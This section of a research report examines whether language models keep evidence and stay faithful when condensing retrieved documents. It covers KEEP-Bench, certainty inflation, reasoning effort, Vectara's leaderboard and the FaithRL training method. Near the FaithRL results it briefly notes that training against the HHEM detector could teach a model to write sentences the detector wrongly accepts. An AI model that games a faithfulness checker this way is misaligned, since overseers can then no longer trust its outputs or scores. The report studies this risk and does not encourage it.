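The notes about the leak and the four surveys are faithful but incomplete, so a test of precision alone would miss what they leave out. The other notes go beyond the report or contradict it, but their wording is close enough to the report's that a quick reading would miss the errors.

### What information theory rules out

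Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let A be the answer to a question, X the documents and Z the note. If the model writes the note from the documents alone, then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

Rewriting a text can't add evidence that the text lacked, and no later step can recover omitted information from the shortened note alone. Suppose a dam opened in one of four equally likely years, two of them in the 1930s. A page that names the year supplies two bits of information. A note that says only "in the 1930s" leaves two possible years, so it supplies one bit.

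Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, use this inequality to argue against storing an AI system's long-term memory as summaries. Whoever writes such a summary doesn't yet know what questions will be asked, so can't tell which details will matter. The paper lists exact values, rejected options, negations, units and timestamps as details at risk, but the inequality can't be used to predict which details a summary will lose. The researchers work for xmemory, which makes a competing kind of memory system.

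The limit still holds when the question is known, but it is much less restrictive because a note only has to keep what is relevant to the question. It can drop nearly all of a page. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) treats this as a separate case, in which the compressor receives both the text and the question. It defines the trade-off between length and error for each question as well as on average, because some questions need more of the text than others.

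A model that searches while it reasons is somewhere in between, because the condensing step has access to the current query but not to what later steps will need.

The inequality also has limited application to language models, because a model draws on its own memory as well as the documents. A note can therefore contain more information about the answer than the pages did, like the FaviComp summary that dated *Skeptic* to 1992. Mutual information also doesn't measure truth. If a note-writer always swapped "yes" and "no", every note would be false, but no information would be lost in this sense, since anyone who knew the rule could reverse it.

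*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) estimates the mutual information between documents and their summaries and finds that it strongly predicts how well a second model performs with the summaries. A Qwen-2.5 compressor with 7 billion parameters wrote summaries 4.6 times as concise as those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with 5.5 times as much information per token. Its summaries therefore held about 1.2 times the information in less than a quarter of the text. However, the estimate measures overall information about the documents, so it can't show whether a summary kept a particular condition.

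### KEEP-Bench: counting the evidence that survives

A direct test has to list the evidence a question requires and look for each piece in the note. *KEEP-BENCH* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 4,102 cases, with sources averaging about 3,100 tokens. It defines a note as faithful if it keeps all the required evidence, which this report calls completeness. A note that kept all the evidence but added unsupported statements could still get full marks.

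The cases come in three kinds:

- **Parallel evidence (900 cases).** A name in the question fits two different things, and the note must keep the evidence for both. One question is about the Prime Minister of Virelia, but the documents describe both a Republic of Virelia and a Federal State of Virelia, with different parliaments.
- **Conditional evidence (1,364 cases).** One step of the reasoning holds only under a stated condition. For example, a region has 45,000 species of wildlife according to one survey from the last century, and the documents say that other surveys give other numbers.
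- **Imbalanced evidence (1,838 cases).** The documents support three or four answers, but at least one of them gets only a single sentence. In a question about returning online purchases, the rules of the EU, China and Japan get several passages, and Australia's gets one sentence.

The parallel and conditional cases use invented names, so a model can't fill gaps from memory. The imbalanced cases use real web pages on science and policy.

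GPT-5.2 judged whether the note entailed each required claim. A case scores 1 if the note entailed all of them and 0 otherwise. Man and colleagues compared 300 of GPT-5.2's decisions with human judgements, and the two agreed on 279, or 93%. Each case's score depends on several decisions, so one mistake can change it.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each system kept all the required evidence. The first four rows are dedicated compression models, and the rest are general language models. The overall figure for GPT-5.4-mini is an average of its four scores, weighted by the number of cases.

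| Compressor | Parallel | Conditional | Science | Policy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOMP (abstractive) | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| RECOMP (extractive) | 1.4 | 2.5 | 11.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| EXIT | 3.0 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| BRIEF-Pro | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.8 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 23.5 | 4.1 | 34.5 | 18.6 |
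| Qwen3 4B | 14.4 | 26.6 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 23.8 | 29.3 | 15.2 | 29.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33.0 | 43.1 | 23.2 | 32.4 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 42.1 | 44.6 | 31.3 | 40.5 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 24.6 | 27.9 | 22.1 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 43.9 | 54.5 | 63.2 | 52.1 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.6 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.9 | 37.0 | 60.3 | 22.6 | 38.7 |
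| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.8 | 70.0 | 45.5 | 65.0 | 61.6 |

Even the best system lost something in a third of the cases, although its context window could hold the sources many times over. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the scores don't show how well the best models would do. The scores are still relevant because systems such as RECON and QUEST use a small model to condense documents, which saves money.

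The general models also had help from their prompts that a working system would lack. The prompts named the difficulty in advance, for instance by telling the model to preserve conditions, and included worked examples. Without the examples, Gemma 4 31B would score about 53% overall instead of 66.8%. Even with this help, GPT-5.4-mini kept the crucial condition in only half of the conditional cases. But Man and colleagues built the cases to be difficult, so losses may be rarer in ordinary searches.

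One case shows how two similarly named things can merge when documents are shortened. The question is which county contains Lirion, a community in the state where the series *Midnight Spotlight* takes place. The documents describe two series with that title, a drama in Virelia and a documentary in Nocturnia. Each state has a Lirion, in a different county. Of the 16 compressors compared on this case, only Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all four required claims.

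Gemma 4 31B wrote that one record places the series in Virelia and another places it in Nocturnia, and then gave both counties. The documents support each statement, and the summary includes both correct answers. But it leaves out the words "drama" and "documentary", so two series appear to be one series with a disputed setting. Llama 3.2 3B mixed up the places and put Virelia in "Derby, Nocturnia".

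In a pilot study with 200 of the parallel questions, Man and colleagues tested whether incomplete notes affect answers. GPT-5.2 gave both correct answers for 94.0% of questions with the original documents, 96.0% with a complete note and 11.5% with an incomplete one. Condensing did no visible harm when the note kept the evidence. The study used only questions for which at least one compressor had produced a complete note, and the two notes for a question could come from different compressors. Some of the incomplete notes may therefore have been worse in other ways too.

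### How small losses add up

An all-or-nothing score is harsh because the claims' chances of surviving multiply. Suppose a question requires five claims, and each survives condensing with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all five survive is 0.95⁵, about 77%. If a second step condenses the note again with the same survival rate per claim, the chance falls to 0.95¹⁰, about 60%.

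Real losses are not independent, but the chance that all five claims survive must still lie between 75% and 95%. It would be 95% if the claims always survived or disappeared together, and 75% if no note ever lost more than one. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the lower end.

The same calculation, run in reverse, gives the rate at which a model keeps individual claims. Each policy case in KEEP-Bench requires four claims, and Gemma 4 31B kept all four in 65.8% of cases. If claims are lost independently, the model kept about 90% of individual claims, which still left about a third of the notes incomplete.

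When larger models fail, they also more often lose only one claim, which is harder to notice than losing most of the evidence. In 991 cases that all four Gemma models got wrong, the smallest model lost exactly one claim 15.8% of the time, and the largest 61.0%.

### Copying and rewriting lose different things

Extractive compressors copy sentences unchanged, but they can choose the wrong ones. Man and colleagues compared an extractive compressor, EXIT, with an abstractive one, BRIEF-Pro, on 2,540 parallel and imbalanced cases that both got wrong. In 70.2% of these cases, EXIT kept some evidence for more than one reading or viewpoint, but not all the required evidence. BRIEF-Pro kept evidence for only one reading or viewpoint in 62.2% of them. A BRIEF-Pro note can therefore look like a complete answer, with no sign that another reading exists.

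Copying leaves gaps because a sentence that shares a name with the question can take the place of one needed to answer it. In the Lirion case, the extractive version of RECOMP used all four of its sentences on places called Lirion. Two give the counties in Virelia and Nocturnia, which the question requires, but the other two are about places in Oregon and New Jersey, and neither television series appears.

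Longer notes help mainly when the compressor is already good. The default limit was two sentences per reasoning step in the parallel and conditional cases, and slightly more than two per viewpoint in the imbalanced cases. When Man and colleagues raised the limit from half the default to twice the default, the three strongest general models gained 32.8 points on average and the three weakest gained 3.9. Gemma 4 31B rose from 33.3% to 71.4% on parallel evidence, with notes still about one-fourteenth the length of the source.

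With more space, BRIEF-Pro's score rose from 8.2% to 63.9% on conditional evidence but only from 0.0% to 0.9% on parallel evidence. The extra space let it add a condition to a line of reasoning already in its output, but rarely led it to include a second line of reasoning.

Better condensing also takes more computation, and saving computation is one reason to condense. The benchmark measures this trade-off with Evidence Preservation Return, which is 6 × √(overall score ÷ computation per case). Among general models, it peaks at moderate sizes, with 5.2 for Gemma 4 E4B and 3.2 for the 31B model. But the highest value, 10.7, is for extractive RECOMP, which uses very little computation and loses required evidence in 95% of cases. A high return is therefore a poor reason to choose a compressor when the answer depends on complete evidence.

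### Where the evidence sits in the documents

The arrangement of the documents affects what survives. Man and colleagues took 400 parallel cases, each with two lines of evidence, and reordered the passages without changing them. Qwen3 8B kept everything in 43.5% of cases when the two lines were next to each other, 41.0% when about half the document separated them, and 38.4% when they were at opposite ends. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 31.1% to 26.2%. Gemma 4 E4B's rate dropped from 51.0% to 42.3% at the middle distance but recovered to 52.1% when the evidence was at opposite ends.

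Evidence that came earlier was also more likely to be kept, by 2.5 to 10.6 percentage points in eight of the nine comparisons. A search engine's ranking may therefore affect which of two equally relevant findings reaches the reasoning model.

*ACoRN* (Kim, Jung and Lee, 2025) attributes much of the loss in abstractive compression to models overlooking information in the middle of a long input. Man and colleagues found no consistent advantage for information at the front, centre or end of the context, so this problem may be smaller for newer models or for inputs of the length they tested.

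Irrelevant or false passages among the retrieved documents can also make the condensed notes less useful. Kim and colleagues had a small model, Flan-T5-large, condense passages that contained the right answer, then added irrelevant passages or passages with factual errors. A second model's accuracy with the resulting notes fell by between 5.68% and 15.92%, and false passages lowered it more than irrelevant ones. Real search results usually mix relevant pages with irrelevant or false ones, so a test that supplies only relevant pages will probably underestimate the losses.

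### Unsupported text gathers near the end

The end of a summary can also be less faithful to the source than the beginning. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided summaries into five equal parts and scored each small factual claim from 0 to 1 by how strongly its best match in the source entailed it. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized 8,000-token Wikipedia texts, the average scores from first part to last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61.

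The decline also appeared in GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 7B, but Mistral 7B's scores stayed roughly level throughout. The decline was less steep in short summaries of 100 to 200 words than in long ones, so it is probably milder in condensed notes, which are usually short. The scoring method may exaggerate the effect somewhat because it compares a claim with one piece of the source at a time, so a closing sentence that correctly combines several passages could get a low score.

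Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles to test whether summaries naturally put their best-supported points first. The scores dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, so the decline isn't a general feature of summaries. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input when choosing the next word. Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to its own earlier output when writing the last sentence as when writing the first or middle one, while Mistral's attention stayed about even. The pattern fits the idea that the model drifts away from the source as it writes, but a correlation in two models doesn't establish the cause.

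### Cautious findings become general ones

The benchmark results above concern whether evidence is kept, but a summary can also keep a finding and state it more broadly than its source supports. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category instead of a specific group, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

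One abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for improving blood sugar control in this group. It omitted the doses, the duration, the placebo comparison and the lack of effect on body mass index.

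Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When asked simply to summarise them, ChatGPT-4o included a broad conclusion in 65 summaries, LLaMA 3.3 70B in 89, DeepSeek in 46 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 40. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" was enough to make a conclusion count as broad, and not every reader would take the present tense as a wider claim. But by the same criterion, when 100 full articles were summarised, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

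Models also make individual claims sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five models rewrote and summarised 500 academic abstracts. Between 15.0% and 24.8% of the claims changed in certainty, depending on the model, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. A language model rated the certainty, and people have not yet validated its ratings on whole documents. On single sentences, the model's ratings matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual's did, though people agreed only weakly with one another.

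Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they believed each scientific claim and found no meaningful link between belief and the change in certainty. So the models don't seem to be replacing what the document says with what they remember, as models do in tests with altered documents. They may instead have picked up the confident style of science journalism, or training on human ratings may have taught them to sound decisive.

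Dropping the word "possible" from a clinical summary can change a patient's treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 labelled findings, such as "possible pneumonia" or "no evidence of" a condition. In summaries for other clinicians, the models kept 50% to 55% of the findings. Of those, 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty and 38% to 42% became definite statements. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this means that only about 23% of all the findings appeared in the summary with their original level of certainty.

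Some of these omissions are reasonable, because a handover summary doesn't need every finding. The test also finds medical terms by matching words and standard concepts, so it may miss some that were reworded. Trouble recognizing levels of certainty doesn't explain most of the models' difficulty, however, since Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the level correctly 78.4% of the time when asked directly.

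Shortening may remove even more of the caution from informal sources. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examines summaries of Japanese YouTube videos and finds that condensing mainly removes conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty are kept more often. A summary of a hesitant speaker's words can therefore read like a careful written source.

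Instructing models to preserve a document's meaning has mixed effects. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Du and colleagues told models to keep uncertain statements uncertain and add no new diagnoses, and the share of retained findings with the right certainty rose to between 56% and 63%. When Belem and colleagues added a similar instruction along with two others, the share of paraphrased scientific findings whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Most of the errors remained, but increases and decreases in certainty were then about equally common, so the bias had nearly disappeared. Naming the quality to preserve seems to work better than a general request for accuracy, though the three studies used different models and texts.

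Using a newer or larger model doesn't reliably prevent these changes either. When rewriting scientific findings as news, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 74.8% of them, and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed 55.7%. In the GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model changed 44.3% and the largest 46.1%.

Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. Most of the change to scientific findings came in the first round, but with radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five. ReSum can similarly condense the same fact several times.

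## Does longer reasoning make the condensed text more faithful?

In Search-o1, the model writes an analysis of the pages before it writes the note. This analysis could plausibly make the note more or less faithful. A model that reasons first can look for the relevant sentence, identify that a finding applies only to one group, and check a draft against the page. But it also has more opportunity to draw conclusions that go beyond the page and copy them into the note.

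*Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports better reference verification at higher effort in a paired study of 1,000 papers. This is some evidence that reasoning helps with checking, but the study didn't test the faithfulness of condensed text. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison establishing that a change improved reasoning while making a model less factually reliable, so the evidence for this trade-off is weaker than its popularity suggests.

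### Reasoning prompts and reasoning models

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, took 100 documents from each of eight datasets: two of news, and one each of chat dialogues, Reddit posts, how-to articles, scientific papers, book chapters and tables. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, summarised them with a plain prompt and with eight strategies meant to make it reason. Three reasoning models (o1, o3 and GPT-5) received only the plain prompt.

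Two automatic checkers scored faithfulness from 0 to 100. SummaC tests for entailment sentence by sentence, and AlignScore is a model trained to rate how well the information in two texts agrees. Two doctoral students also rated five of the systems from 1 to 5 on three datasets. In the columns marked "two examples", the prompt included two sample summaries.

| System | SummaC, no examples | AlignScore, no examples | SummaC, two examples | AlignScore, two examples | Human rating |
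|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 34.1 | 72.2 | 35.3 | 57.6 | 4.22 |
| Think step by step | 33.0 | 60.9 | 33.0 | 60.9 | – |
| Extract sentences first | 33.8 | 61.7 | 33.1 | 59.5 | 3.98 |
| Write and answer questions first | 32.1 | 62.1 | 32.0 | 62.7 | – |
| Cite evidence | 33.6 | 62.2 | 32.1 | 59.7 | – |
| Summarise parts, then merge | 30.7 | 67.3 | 30.4 | 62.0 | 4.22 |
| Plan first | 29.5 | 60.3 | 29.9 | 60.6 | – |
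| Criticise and revise | 31.7 | 60.1 | 31.1 | 59.5 | – |
| Pick the best of several | 31.0 | 60.0 | 31.4 | 58.2 | 4.27 |
| o1 | 33.7 | 65.7 | 33.4 | 65.4 | – |
| o3 | 32.8 | 69.6 | 33.3 | 63.4 | – |
| GPT-5 | 34.5 | 72.9 | 35.9 | 70.0 | 4.42 |

Yuan and Zhang conclude that prompted strategies often make summaries more like the human reference summaries but less faithful, and that reasoning models tend to do the opposite. The detailed scores support this only weakly. When prompts include no examples, the plain prompt beats every strategy on AlignScore by 5 to 12 points. For four of the strategies (citing, planning, revising and picking the best), most of the gap comes from a single news dataset, where they scored 6 to 12 and the plain prompt scored 83. Across the other seven datasets, these four trail the plain prompt by only 1 to 3 points.

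Some of the scores also look unreliable. On how-to articles without examples, eight systems have AlignScores between 37 and 48, while step-by-step thinking, extraction, question-writing and o1 score between 76 and 95. On multi-document news, those four score between 33 and 52 and the rest between 86 and 91. A change of prompt is unlikely to cause this reversal, so the scoring may have differed between systems. On every dataset, the step-by-step results are identical to two decimal places with and without examples, and three of o1's eight results with examples match the step-by-step results.

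With two examples, all eight strategies score higher than the plain prompt on AlignScore but lower on SummaC. GPT-5 scores highest on both checkers, but it differs from GPT-4.1 in much more than reasoning.

A summarising strategy can cause an error, as happened with one of the how-to articles. The article recommends cutting vegetables into pieces of 2 to 3 inches for cooking, but allows longer pieces if they will be eaten raw. When GPT-4.1 summarised the article in parts and merged the results, it applied the cooking length to all pieces. With the plain prompt it kept the distinction, as did GPT-5.

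### Do the scores punish paraphrase?

Yuan and Zhang found that strategy groups with more new wording scored lower on SummaC. Rewording may introduce errors, but a checker may also fail to recognise a faithful paraphrase.

The human ratings suggest that the checkers do penalise some legitimate rewording. On the table dataset, summarising in parts had a lower AlignScore than the plain prompt (76.5 against 93.8), but the raters found it more faithful (4.30 against 3.90 out of 5). On how-to articles, the plain prompt's AlignScore was only 40.7, but the raters gave it 4.60. There were only two raters, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large enough to make AlignScore a poor estimate of how much of a summary is faithful.

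The raters also scored GPT-5 higher than the plain prompt for completeness (4.48 against 3.82) but lower for conciseness (3.17 against 4.03). Its summaries averaged 36% of the source's length, compared with 29% for the plain prompt, so they may be more complete partly because they are longer.

### The same model with more or less thinking

A better test changes the amount of reasoning and keeps the model and prompt the same. Yuan and Zhang did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose thinking budget limits how many tokens it can use for reasoning. These are the AlignScores:

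| Thinking budget | News | Scientific papers | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2 | 87.8 | 98.9 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 97.6 | 99.4 |
| 1,024 | 52.8 | 74.7 | 98.7 |

These results only partly support the idea that a little reasoning helps and a lot does harm. The middle budget did best on all three datasets, but the SummaC scores don't confirm the pattern. On scientific papers, SummaC was highest with the largest budget, at 53.2 against 48.3 with no thinking. For GPT-5, Yuan and Zhang report that AlignScore fell steadily as they raised the reasoning setting from minimal to high, while SummaC fell less sharply.

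Two other evaluations compare the same model with and without reasoning. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), Qwen3-235B scored 95.3% on faithfulness in the ordinary version and 93.9% in the thinking version, while both versions of GLM-4.6 scored 95.5%. However, large reasoning models led in completeness and conciseness.

In a Chinese-language evaluation from the University of Hong Kong, Claude 4 Opus scored 96 for faithfulness without thinking and 92 with it, and Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 88 and 84. With thinking, their factual correctness scores rose from 64 to 73 and from 57 to 60, respectively. The published faithfulness scores are all multiples of four, so a four-point gap could come from a single test item.

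These paired results suggest that reasoning leaves faithfulness about the same or lowers it slightly. The gain in completeness could still matter for condensed notes, since the models in KEEP-Bench often dropped required evidence.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human summaries with those of five models. The human summaries won 68% of the comparisons on faithfulness. That share fell to 65% when the models first listed the main claims and the evidence for each, and to 64% when they checked a draft against the source and revised it. Both methods direct the reasoning towards the document, but the improvement is small.

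### Vectara's leaderboard

Much of the public discussion about reasoning and faithfulness relies on a leaderboard from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software and tools for detecting and correcting unsupported statements. Each model summarises a set of articles, with instructions to use only the passage, make no inferences and write at most 20% of the original length. Vectara's detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5, leaving out articles the model declined to summarise.

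A single detector does all the scoring, so its mistakes can affect the whole ranking. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers acknowledge that such detectors have limitations and introduce a second scorer, FaithJudge.

In early 2025, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* compared four reasoning models with similar models that don't reason:

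| Reasoning model | Ordinary model | Rate with reasoning | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B | 16.1% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3% | 3.9% |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.8% | 1.3% |

QwQ-32B-Preview, which had the highest rate, is also the model that condenses the pages in Search-o1's main experiments.

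Vectara then tested whether the reasoning itself was the cause. When it gave DeepSeek-V3 the reasoning that R1 had written for each article, V3's rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered it to 1.5%. The cause therefore seems to be how R1 writes its summaries, perhaps because of its training, rather than the reasoning itself.

Many of R1's additions were true. For example, one article described plants in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 called them cannabis. Vectara had five people review 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had passed one model's summary and failed the other's. They found unsupported statements in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. They classed 33 of those R1 summaries and 7 of those V3 summaries as benign, meaning that a reader would accept the additions as common knowledge or sound inference. The sample includes only pairs on which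 HHEM's verdicts differed, so it exaggerates the difference between the models. In a condensed note, even a benign addition would look as if it came from the search results.

Other scorers gave different results. In Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, pairs of language models used as judges also rated R1 worse than V3, but by about one percentage point instead of ten. They rated o1 better than GPT-4o, the reverse of HHEM's result. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports FaithJudge hallucination rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8% for a later version of R1, both reasoning models, compared with 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 15.9% for GPT-4o.

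In late 2025, Vectara replaced the 1,000 articles in its hallucination benchmark with more than 7,700, because the leading models' scores had become close. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, like a manual on the start-up settings of an electronic device. Hallucination rates were higher on the new articles, so the old and new rates can't be compared. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest new rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

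Among newer models, the website CodingFleet lists Vectara hallucination rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. CodingFleet also claims that reasoning modes multiply hallucinations two to three times in every model family, far more than the paired comparisons of summaries show. A ranking of different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, training and style. None of these figures covers the strongest models of late 2026.

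### The role of training

If R1's training causes the problem, different training might avoid it. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, usually the models they were built from. Some of the reasoning models were trained first to imitate worked examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. These models answered more questions correctly than their counterparts. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, R1 scored 28.5% and V3 scored 23.8%.

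Models trained with only one of the two stages mostly got worse. DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 5.9%, down from 9.7%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only to imitate R1 averaged 25.6% over two question sets, down from 35.2%.

But these tests measure recall, because Yao and colleagues supplied no documents and even removed the excerpts that come with TriviaQA. R1 remembers more than V3 but, by Vectara's measure, summarises less faithfully, so we can't assume that training that improves recall also makes condensed notes more faithful.

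Even the result for recall is disputed. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, which reports that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after a model has learned from examples.

Yao and colleagues also report that a model's final answer sometimes doesn't match its own reasoning, most often when the model has had only reinforcement learning. A condensing model with this fault could analyse a page correctly and still write a note that contradicts the analysis.

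### Correct answers with unfaithful reasoning

The reverse also happens. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, gave small reasoning models a passage and a question about it. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then judged whether the passage supported each sentence of the reasoning. These are the results on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles:

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
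|---|---|---|
| Answer is faithful | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| Every reasoning sentence is faithful | 6.0% | 28.4% |
| Every key reasoning sentence is faithful | 39.1% | 52.9% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reasoning because one unfaithful sentence makes the whole chain count as unfaithful. If each sentence has a 21% chance of being unfaithful, independently of the others, a chain of 12 sentences is entirely faithful only 6% of the time. Counting only the sentences most relevant to the answer reduces this effect, but the reasoning still scores well below the answers.

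Even when the answer was correct, unfaithful sentences made up 21.0% of the DeepSeek model's reasoning and 8.3% of Qwen's. To test whether these sentences do harm, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on them. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of the new questions and Qwen to 48.8%. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept the question with the most errors out of every five. Still, they show that a misreading that didn't spoil one answer can spoil another, which is a risk when a later step uses a condensed note for a new purpose.

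Ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce such misreadings. When Nie and colleagues used GRPO, a common method, and rewarded only correct answers, the DeepSeek model's answers became more faithful but its reasoning became less so. Their alternative, FaithRL, rewards individual steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning, and Vectara's HHEM checks each sentence against the passage.
2. At the first unfaithful sentence, the software cuts the reasoning off, and the model continues again from the faithful part.
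3. Training compares the two versions. If the original earns a reward of R and the new one R′, the shared beginning in effect receives their average, (R + R′)/2. The new ending receives (R′ − R)/2, and the old ending receives the same amount with the opposite sign.
4. If the answer is correct, each faithful sentence earns +1 and each unfaithful one −1. If the answer is wrong, the whole chain earns −1.

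For example, if the original gets −1 and the new version gets +1, the shared beginning gets 0, the old ending gets −1 and the new ending gets +1. Training therefore discourages the error and the text after it, but not the sound steps before it. Further penalties stop the model from collecting rewards by repeating safe sentences.

The results below are averages over five question sets, with accuracy given as F1.

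| Model | Faithful answers: before / GRPO / FaithRL | F1: before / GRPO / FaithRL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 66.2 / 77.3 / 79.8 | 44.9 / 38.7 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 80.0 / 83.5 | 60.2 / 63.7 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 81.8 / 91.5 | 69.3 / 69.9 / 73.7 |

Among correct answers on NewsQA, the share of unfaithful reasoning sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Without restarting from the faithful part, only 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers were faithful, barely more than before training. Qwen3-1.7B was more faithful with FaithRL than with GRPO, and generated about one-eighth as many tokens.

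The method has been tried only on small models, and mainly on answering questions, not on writing notes. Training a model against HHEM could also teach it to write sentences that HHEM wrongly accepts, although a different model judged the results.

### Reasoning before writing a note

Reasoning before condensing the retrieved documents probably makes the note more complete, but not more faithful. Search-o1 keeps this analysis out of the main reasoning, but that offers little protection because the model can still copy an unsupported step from the analysis into the note.

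The instructions also matter. Vectara's prompt forbids inference, while Search-o1's prompt tells the model to continue solving the original problem. QwQ-32B-Preview's rate of 16.1% was measured with the stricter prompt on mostly simpler texts, so its Search-o1 notes may well contain unsupported statements more often. The small gains from listing evidence and checking drafts suggest that reasoning about what the page supports improves faithfulness more than reasoning about the answer to the question.

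The highest reasoning setting is not a safe default either. An operator can test this by condensing the same pages for the same queries with thinking off, limited and unrestricted, then counting both unsupported statements and missing evidence. The notes should have the same length limit in all three conditions, because a longer note could look more complete just from having more room.

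## Where do errors arise in a working research system, and how far do they travel?

Most of the experiments so far tested a single condensing step, but a working research system chains several. One model call condenses the search results, another combines the condensed texts into a longer note, and a third writes the report. If the cited pages don't support a sentence in the report, the error may have arisen at any of these steps.

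Suppose a web page describes a dam as safe at water levels below 40 metres. The first note keeps the limit, a second note written from the first drops it, and the report written from the second calls the dam safe. Comparing the report with the page reveals the error but not the step that introduced it. The model that wrote the report repeated its input faithfully, so a better model at that step would make the same mistake. Finding the faulty step requires comparing each note and the report with the text it was written from. This also catches errors that never reach the report because no later step used the note.

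### Testing each step against its own input

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested the individual steps of TrajectoryKit, Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent. These were the top three open-source deep research systems on DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of report-writing tasks. In each system, a searcher condenses retrieved pages, a researcher writes notes from the searcher's output, and an orchestrator directs the work and produces the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

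The test takes one sentence from a step's output and goes through four checks, with GPT-5 mini as the judge:

1. The judge copies out the passages in the step's input that support the sentence. If they support it only partly or not at all, the sentence is a hallucination, which here means an unsupported statement.
2. The judge sets aside any passages without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is "uncited input reliance".
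3. If the sentence has no citation of its own, the error is "uncited output".
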